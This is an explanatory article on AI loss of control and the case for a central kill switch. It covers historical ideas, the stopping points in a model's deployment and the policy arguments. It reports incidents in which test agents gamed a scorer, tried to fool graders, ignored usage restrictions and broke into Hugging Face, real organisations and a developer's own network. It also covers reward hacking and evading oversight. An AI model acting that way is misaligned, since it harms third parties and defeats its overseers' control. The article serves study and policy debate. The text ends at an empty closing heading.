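# Loss of control of AI and the case for a central kill switch

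## What "Skynet", loss of control and a kill switch mean

Skynet is the military computer network in the *Terminator* films that attacks humanity when its operators try to switch it off. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), the name has become shorthand for the worry that people will build machines capable enough to escape human control and will then be unable to stop them. One answer is a kill switch, a means of stopping an AI system in an emergency. Some proposals would give the switch to a central authority instead of leaving it with the company that built the system. By 2026, legislators had drafted shutdown bills, and one government order had taken two AI models offline.

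### The Skynet story

In *The Terminator* (1984), a company called Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet for the American nuclear command, which trusts it to run the whole defence network. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Congress funds the system, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence decisions from humans. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it launches missiles at Russia, correctly expecting Russia to fire back at the United States.

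People who want a central switch and people who distrust one can both cite this plot. Those who want one can point to a machine that resisted shutdown, and to operators who tried to switch it off only once it had the means to fight back. Those who distrust one can argue that the fatal step came twenty-five days earlier, when the government put every weapon under one system and left nothing outside it that could compensate if it failed. The analogy with a central kill switch is loose, since Skynet is a machine in command of weapons and a central switch would put people in command of machines. But part of the warning still applies, because when one control decides everything, nothing else can make up for a fault in it.

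In two of the sequels, attempts to shut the machines down fail. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the heroes set out to destroy Skynet's central core but discover that it has none, because the software already runs on thousands of ordinary servers around the world. In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), the human resistance obtains a signal that is supposed to deactivate the machines, but Skynet planted it and uses it to find and destroy the resistance's headquarters. The films aren't evidence about real machines, but a layperson who has seen them may already have a rough idea of the practical difficulties of shutting down an AI.

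### The idea before the films

The worry is older than cinema. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press of Christchurch, under the name Cellarius. He argued, with a good deal of irony, that people were creating their own successors, and that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If readers thought this impossible, he added, that proved the mischief was already done. A society that cannot bear to do without its machines cannot use a kill switch, whether or not the machines resist. Butler also wondered, in passing, "what machine dies entirely in every part at one and the same instant?"

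The mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, mentioned the power switch in a BBC radio talk, *Can digital computers think?* (1951). He said that people might be able to keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that humans would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger remote, though not astronomically so, and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

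In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained why such a switch might fail. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that people could fail to stop a machine in time because it acted faster than they did, even if it was not cleverer than people in general. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. With such a machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also described a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt before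 learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener also described something close to the plot of *The Terminator* twenty-four years before the film. He expected that engineers would use learning machines to control the button in a nuclear war. Since nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, they would have to train it on war games. If the scoring rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener's machine could do this without being self-aware or hostile.

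### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the science, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Some bills and official reports define it more narrowly or more broadly.

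The words "extremely costly" widen the definition to include cases where a working switch exists but hardly anyone would dare to use it, for instance because the system runs an electricity grid. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss of control. In active loss of control, the AI system itself undermines oversight by concealing what it does or evading attempts to stop it. In passive loss of control, which is Butler's case, people hand over so many decisions that their formal authority no longer means much. The chapter concentrates on active loss of control, as do most arguments about kill switches.

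Misuse is a different problem from loss of control. A criminal who has an AI system write fraudulent e-mails is still in control of it. The two can overlap, because somebody could deliberately instruct a system to free itself from human control. Bengio and colleagues mention malice and the sincere belief that AI systems ought to be under less human control as possible motives. Such a case would begin as misuse and become loss of control once nobody, including the instigator, could regain control of the system.

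Ordinary malfunction is also different from loss of control. AI systems state falsehoods confidently, lose their way in long tasks and sometimes behave alarmingly. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Bengio and colleagues count that as misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. It was not loss of control in their sense, because the developer could still correct or withdraw the chatbot. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers can repair a malfunction, and closing an account may be enough to stop a criminal, but the hard case for any switch is a system whose own behaviour undermines attempts to stop it.

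According to Bengio and colleagues, three conditions would have to hold together for that to happen. The system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. They describe the environment in terms of the importance of the processes the system touches, its access to channels such as the internet or cloud computers, and its permissions, such as authority to run code or move money. A customer-service chatbot has few such opportunities, but a system that can rent cloud computers might copy its own software to them. Limits on access and permissions therefore reduce the risk before an emergency, whereas a kill switch is for when other precautions have failed. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect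 that the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

### How a frontier model runs

What a kill switch can do depends on what there physically is to switch off. The systems in question are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Training one takes weeks or months on thousands of chips and produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy and enough compute (chips and computing time) can run it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which is more than a typical AI chip can hold in memory but fits on a pocket-sized drive. Many leading developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

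Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. The operator loads the weights into a group of linked chips, each holding part of them, and the group forms one working copy of the model. A copy can serve many users at once, but according to Bengio and colleagues at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so operators run many copies, often in several data centres and often on machines rented from a cloud company. When a user sends a question, the developer's software checks the account, passes the text to a copy with spare capacity and returns the answer as the model generates it, a word or part of a word at a time. The software sends the earlier conversation along with each new question, so the next one may go to a copy in another building, and switching off one rack of machines would hardly disturb the service.

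An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It consists of the same model and an ordinary program that calls it in a loop. The program sends the model a description of the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs an action, such as a command to run. The program runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, repeating this until the task is finished or somebody halts it. The program may run on a customer's laptop while the model runs in a distant data centre, and halting either one breaks the loop. A halt does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending e-mails, or stop programs it has started on other machines.

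### Where people can stop it

This arrangement gives people six main places at which to intervene, from the narrowest to the bluntest.

| Stopping point | How it works | What stops | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's task | Halt the program that runs the loop, or withdraw its passwords and permissions | A single job | The user, or the firm that deployed the agent |
| A user's account | Revoke the login or access key | Everything that customer runs through the service | The developer |
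| The serving software | Take the model out of service, or send requests to an older model | The model, for every customer of that service | The developer, or a cloud company that offers the model |
| The cloud account | Suspend the machines that the developer rents | Everything the developer runs with that cloud company | The cloud company |
| The chips | Shut down or disconnect the servers | Every program on those machines, whether or not it has to do with AI | The data-centre operator |
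| The power | Cut the mains supply and the backup supply | The whole site | The site operator, together with the electricity supplier |

Cutting the power is in a sense the surest of these, but asking the electricity company to do it would not be enough, because data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails. None of the six erases the model either. The weights remain in storage, and someone can load them again the next morning. That is useful if the shutdown was a mistake, but it is a weakness if the danger was real. The developer may also have no way to stop a copy running on a stranger's machines.

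### Kill switch, central switch and control centre

A kill switch is any means of using one of these stopping points in an emergency, from halting the software to cutting the power. In practice it is usually a procedure rather than a red button. Somebody notices a problem, somebody with authority decides what to do, an operator carries out the decision, and somebody checks that the system has stopped.

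Military terms help show how much such a procedure demands of people. A writer for The Conversation classified weapons by the human's role in the decision to fire. The Patriot anti-missile system can select a target but engages only after a person presses a button to confirm, so the human is "in the loop". Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, can select a target and fire unless a person presses an abort button in time, so the human is "on the loop". With a mine, the human is "off the loop" because nobody can stop the explosion. The writer described a separate loop for policy, where the rules for picking targets are chosen, and placed Skynet beyond human control in both loops. An AI kill switch resembles the abort button on Phalanx, because the system keeps running unless a person acts in time.

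Sir Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, had called for an "umbilical cord" between human and machine. The writer also pointed out that a satellite link can fail in combat, and that it was not clear whether BAE's experimental drone Taranis would then circle, fly home or do something else. The designers of any remote kill switch for AI must also decide whether a system stops or continues when it loses contact with the people who hold the switch.

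Developers that run their own models already have a kind of kill switch, because they control the serving software. A central switch would let an authority outside the developer shut down models across many developers, either by ordering the shutdown or by carrying it out itself. The physical act may be the same, but the outside authority makes the final decision. An order works only if the company obeys and its engineers are still able to act. To carry out the shutdown itself, the authority needs its own technical route into the software or the chips. It then needs nobody's cooperation, but it must keep everyone else from using that route.

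A control centre is a standing body that watches many AI systems and can order action against them. A minister who has the legal power to shut down any model, but who learns of emergencies from the news, has a central switch but no control centre. The minister is like Wiener's patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who has no sensation. A public institute that monitors every large developer but can only publish its findings has the information but lacks the authority to act. A control centre would have both, with staff on duty to use them. It could begin with the narrower stopping points, suspending one agent's task or one customer's account before it shut down a model for everybody.

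## The case that capable machines could escape human control

A central switch is worth having only if an AI system might one day behave in a way that ordinary measures, such as a developer withdrawing its own product, would fail to stop. The argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so nobody can read a system's goals in its code. People find out what a system will do by testing it.
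2. For most goals, a system has a better chance of success if it keeps running, keeps its access and gains resources.
3. AI systems are becoming more capable, and people are giving them longer tasks with less supervision.
4. A system that is able to act against its overseers, and whose goal they are about to frustrate, might therefore act against them.

Good evidence shows that training produces behaviour nobody asked for, and that capability and autonomy are rising. The claim about resources was at first purely theoretical, but events in 2026 gave it some support. The final step, from having a reason to resist people to actually resisting them, is still mostly inference.

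### Why a trained system's goals are uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make whatever earned a high score more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, which is the weakness Wiener saw in his war games. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

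Newer models cheat in more elaborate ways. OpenAI reviewed a training run for one of its internal models and found that the model had searched more and more often for hidden files and for the code that graded it, and that the training had reinforced the habit. Attempts to fix one fault may create another. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing e-mail secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to protect models against hidden instructions in the text they read.

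Testing catches some of this, but a result holds only for the conditions of the test. OpenAI measured how often a model would break into computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging for people designing safeguards, but it also means that the same model can look safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

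### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, illustrated the second step in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so if it is sufficiently capable, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. It also has a reason to break into other machines, because more computing power would let it calculate further ahead. Nobody has to program it to protect itself or take over other machines, since both behaviors follow from its goal of winning at chess.

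The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent machine would not automatically be kinder. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate aims help with so many final goals that very different agents would pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, gaining resources and protecting one's goal from alteration. An agent that protects its goal would have a reason to resist repair as well as shutdown, since a repaired chess robot might no longer try to win at chess.

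Omohundro and Bostrom described what would be useful to an idealised agent, which is not enough to predict what a particular product will do. Their reasoning applies only to a system that pursues an outcome in the world over time and understands that people may interrupt it. A chatbot that answers a question and stops gains little by staying on, but an agent with a task lasting several days might gain more, unless stopping on request is one of its aims. Researchers have built formal models of how to give an agent that aim.

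### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, something similar to the chess robot thought experiment happened at OpenAI, which was testing the hacking skills of several models. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, without internet access. It also told them to use only the intended flaw. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way.

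Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how some agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way on 8 July to leave messages for one another on an internal server. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking turned off for the test.

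On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined an attack on the company. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. Copies of Sol also moved some private test data into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data.

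The agents did all this because of a mistaken assumption about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. (Their conclusions are on record because these models write out their reasoning before they act.) They spent the following days trying to find out how the scorer worked or how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have had full marks by handing in the flags.

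Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. The system judged that about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers in its own account, but it and the investigators agree that the agents were trying to pass a test.

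### Incidents elsewhere

The attack prompted other organisations to check their own records. On 30 July Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during hacking tests. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. According to Hindustan Times, one model read a user's personal information, one downloaded user data and deleted records at a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, one compromised unrelated accounts before backing off, and one published a malicious software package that real systems installed. A mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet in these cases, so they had not broken out of the test environment.

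In a similar case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In September OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had accessed four government websites, including a Medicare statistics portal, where they wrote files. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had accessed anyone's medical or criminal records. In October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that agents from several developers had read personal data and confidential business records at Indian organisations, again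 during research and testing. In The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, an unnamed senior official identified the developers as OpenAI and Anthropic and called the damage relatively limited.

Counts of such incidents vary widely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or roughly 340 in total. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the security company Manifold lists 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Both counts could be right, because a definition that includes every agent that strays from its instructions will produce a much larger number than one that requires harm. Both also depend largely on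 which incidents people chose to report.

Some alarms about AI were false. When technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the causes were a lack of network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router.

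### From exceeding a task to resisting control

None of these cases meets the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because people regained control and the harm was bearable. In September, a United Nations scientific panel set a lower threshold, defining loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July attack comes closer to meeting that definition, because for days nobody at OpenAI was effectively constraining the agents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening.

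People eventually stopped the agents, but a large share of those in the attack, including its main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them unexpectedly, and they don't connect it with any decision to end the attack. Activity had already died down when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Other agents carried on inside OpenAI's network until the company began shutting down the test runs on 19 July. People had working means of stopping the agents throughout, but for much of that time nobody knew there was a reason to use them.

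The argument depends on agents resisting shutdown, and the July records contain little evidence of that. Many agents did nearly the opposite, volunteering for experiments that would probably end or ruin their own runs so that the group could learn how the scorer worked. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated because it would be giving up its chance to pass, then judged that the "sacrifice" was "rational". This counts against the idea that capable systems are bound to develop a survival instinct. It fits Omohundro's reasoning better than it might seem to, because in his account survival matters only as a means to other goals. An agent that has already spoiled its own chances and counts other agents' success as a gain loses little by stopping. But the same reasoning predicts that an agent that still expects to succeed will resist, and the July attack did not test such an agent.

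The claim about resources has more support. Of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues had classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, whether or not they had a clear use for them. The main motive was to understand a scorer, not to seek power, but that is only partly reassuring. Omohundro's robot has no interest in power either, and it breaks into other machines to play better chess. But the agent that handed out the most work on the message board seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once it became clear that the servers there had no connection with its task, whereas a system that wanted access for its own sake would presumably have stayed.

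In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior," after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

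In their written reasoning, the agents often noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical. A few declined to take part, but most carried on. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to gain access. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. The agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer and get around security checks, but rarely wrote about hiding from people. One caveat to these findings is that the investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, and Sol had taken part in the attack.

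The closest thing to open resistance comes from a smaller and less well-documented case. In October, the company Trajectory Labs gave agents the impossible task of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them repeatedly never to stop. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language account based on reporting by BleepingComputer, about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the problem set. The researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site. Some agents recognised the substitution and returned to the real site, and when the direct route closed they looked for others. These agents worked around a restriction that people had imposed in response to their behaviour, but they had been told to persist, and Epoch AI could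 not confirm which model was involved.

The agreed scope of the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether the July agents would have done something worse under other circumstances. The final step of the argument depends on that question, and no published evidence from 2026 settles it.

### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has long rejected the Skynet story of machines turning on humans. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Animals have survival instincts because evolution selected for them, but machines did not evolve, so they argued that machines will have such drives only if somebody builds them in. LeCun also expects that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and that a different kind of machine, designed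 to plan towards explicit objectives, could have guardrails included in those objectives.

The agents that volunteered to end their own runs support LeCun's view. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on instinct, and the agents that took over other people's servers in July had no evolutionary history either. A task and the mistaken belief that the servers would help with it were enough. OpenAI had also given its agents a guardrail by telling them which flaw to use, but they treated the rule as an obstacle. LeCun could answer that an instruction given to a language model is much weaker than a constraint built into a planner. That may be right, but such planners do not yet exist at the frontier, and a kill switch would have to deal with the systems that companies actually run.

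Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more practical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They argue that organisations test new technology first and adopt it slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences. A system that followed instructions so literally that it would cause a catastrophe in pursuit of a trivial goal would fail in many smaller ways long before anyone trusted it with anything important. They recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as monitoring, audits, fail-safes and giving each system only the permissions it needs.

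The July attack offers evidence for both sides. The model mainly responsible was still being tested and acquired access that nobody had granted, so a developer cannot count on slow adoption to keep a capable system away from the outside world. But many of the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend were missing. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to these tests, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In its full technical report, OpenAI (2026) also concluded that the guardrails it uses for products would have detected the attack as unsafe. OpenAI made these judgements about its own safeguards in hindsight, but if they are roughly correct, ordinary engineering could have prevented this attack. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have underrated how easily a leading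 developer could fail to take such precautions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable reasoners and that building bigger ones will not produce general intelligence. But in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he warned that a system can do great damage without being superintelligent if it is unreliable, widely used and connected to things that matter. The July agents are a fair example. They got into Hugging Face even though they misjudged the scorer, overwrote one another's work and sometimes ignored one another's requests to pause. His doubts are more relevant to whether such agents could stay out of human control for long. Breaking into an unsuspecting company takes less competence than evading people for months while they search for the agents, cut off their computers and repair the flaws they depend on.

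### How far apart the experts are

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is among the more worried. He wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. People who work on AI safety are more likely than others to have thought hard about the problem, but also to have chosen the work because they were already worried.

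Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader sample in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These figures are impressions, not measurements, but they make it hard to call the worry a fringe opinion or to claim that the field regards catastrophe as likely.

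The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. The attack on Hugging Face came five months later. In a September essay quoted by IBTimes UK, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful, though he was arguing for slower development. His forecast can be checked by September 2027, when the period he named ends.

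## The case for a central kill switch or control centre

On 23 July 2026, ten days after Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. Lieu is a progressive Democrat from California with a degree in computer science, and Moran is a conservative Republican from Texas. Their bill would require the largest developers to keep a working way to slow or stop their most powerful models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

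People who support such measures often run three claims together:

1. Every powerful AI system needs a reliable means of stopping it.
2. An authority outside the developer must be able to order a shutdown.
3. One body must hold the switch for all developers and be able to operate it itself.

Each claim is stronger than the last and needs more evidence. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) points out that factories, subways and even jet skis have kill switches, and that American agencies can order contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. The kill switches support having a switch for AI, and the recalls support giving an outside authority the power to order its use. The recalls don't support the third claim, because the manufacturer takes the product back and no agency has a button that stops every car. The bill doesn't go as far as the third claim either,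 because it leaves the technical means of shutdown with the developers.

Few people oppose having a way to stop a powerful AI system. Rep. Ted Lieu wants a kill switch because an agent may pursue a harmless task without common sense. If he gives his son $4 for milk that now costs $5, he writes, the boy comes home without milk and does not rob a bank for the extra dollar. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, makes a commercial argument in a press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). He expects developers who can monitor and shut down their agents to work faster and win customers that their competitors can't. If he is right, though, developers have good reason to build the switch without a law. The case for giving outsiders the power to shut down an agent has to rest on situations in which the developer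 has a switch but does not want to use it, or does not know that it should.

### Who gains and who is harmed

A developer earns money while its model runs, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. During OpenAI's test in July, for example, its agents attacked Hugging Face's servers. Lawsuits and lost customers give a company some reason to be careful, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

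Governments regulate aircraft for much the same reason. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed treating frontier models similarly. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that presented unacceptable risks. He would limit this power to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the proposal went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington, and was sure to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That suspicion is a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to write the rules, though it doesn't refute Amodei's argument.

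Two days later, the Commerce Department made Amodei's own company, Anthropic, withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a tester found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had put its product before safety. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about. Whoever was right, Anthropic was judging the safety of a product it was selling, which is a reason to let someone else decide. That need not be the government alone, and Amodei had asked for an independent assessment first.

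### Why a company may not stop alone

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a GPT-4-era essay by the campaign group ControlAI, describes the leading companies as in a stand-off, in which each says that if it does not build smarter-than-human AI, others will do so more dangerously. A company that stops alone loses ground and may achieve little, because its customers can move to a rival whose model is just as risky.

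Anthropic made a similar complaint in June, saying that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable could. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone. An order covering every comparable model would have dealt with the danger without putting one company at a disadvantage, but Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans for such an order.

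The same problem exists between countries, and it is central to the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt dangerous AI development and deployment on demand, which is much broader than an emergency stop for one model. They want governments to build it before there is any agreement to use it, and they favour an eventual halt that could last decades. They judged that three alternatives carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe: light regulation, an American government project to develop advanced AI first, and a stand-off in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restated that conclusion in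 April.

These judgements depend heavily on the belief that superintelligent AI, if built soon, would escape human control by default and probably cause extinction. A reader who finds this unlikely will be less worried by the alternatives. But the argument for having the option to stop assumes much less. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch need not mean shutting down all AI development. It would give countries the option of agreeing to stop and enforcing the agreement. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly wrote that society could not currently choose to stop the creation of a superintelligence, and ought to be able to.

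The competition argument supports rules that bind every developer, but not necessarily a single body to enforce them. The American government project would give one state control of AI, but Barnett and Scher rate its risk of war and of permanent bad government as high. Amodei prefers coordination among democracies, with each country keeping full authority over its own affairs.

### Incidents that cross company lines

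ControlAI imagines an engineer who notices a serious problem in another company's system. The engineer might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. ControlAI also imagines a regulator that receives evidence of an emergency and has to stop several companies' systems at once, but has no infrastructure to do it.

Some events in 2026 came close to this. After Hugging Face locked out its attackers, other agents kept operating inside OpenAI's network for days. The intrusions in India involved agents from more than one developer, and no single developer could have seen their full extent from its own records. A body that received reports from developers and victims might have connected such events sooner, if someone had noticed and reported them.

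This is the best argument for a central body, but it supports one that collects information. Moran introduced a separate bill in June to create a federal framework for reporting incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An office that collects reports does not need the power to shut anything down, as long as it can quickly reach the people who have that power.

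### Preparing before the emergency

Lieu's favourite example is the June order, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everybody. Lieu objects that officials had to improvise with an export rule never designed for AI emergencies, with no defined thresholds of risk and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. His bill would set up a graduated response, ranging from slowing a system to shutting it down, depending on the danger. Rozenshtein adds that using export law could deny access to some of the foreign researchers needed to repair the fault.

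The improvised order stopped both models the same evening or soon after, which in one respect counts against Lieu's position. But this was an easy case, because Anthropic ran the models itself, had a working way to withdraw them, and obeyed the order.

Some preparations take years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) warns that tracking AI chips will get harder the longer governments wait. It also argues that regulating a dangerous system after its release would take far more intrusive measures than acting earlier, and might be impossible. These arguments support building switches and settling legal authority in advance, but leave open whether the body with that authority should operate the switches itself.

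### Who can be held to account

A company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders. A legislature can require a public authority to publish its reasons, and courts can overturn its decisions. For people who think a handful of companies should not decide how much risk everyone else runs, this accountability is a strong reason to give a public authority the final decision.

Amodei accepts part of this, but he worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He wants checks on both, so he asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He goes further on the government's own fully autonomous weapons, suggesting that judges or a legal review panel might control the off switch, which would put it outside the military chain of command.

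The June order fell well short of what he had asked for. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless", and the government had not published its legal basis. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting, so it had some reason to suspect a grudge. A public authority is more accountable than a company only if the law makes it so. Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority for the order was plausible, but that Congress needs to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

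### When an order might not be enough

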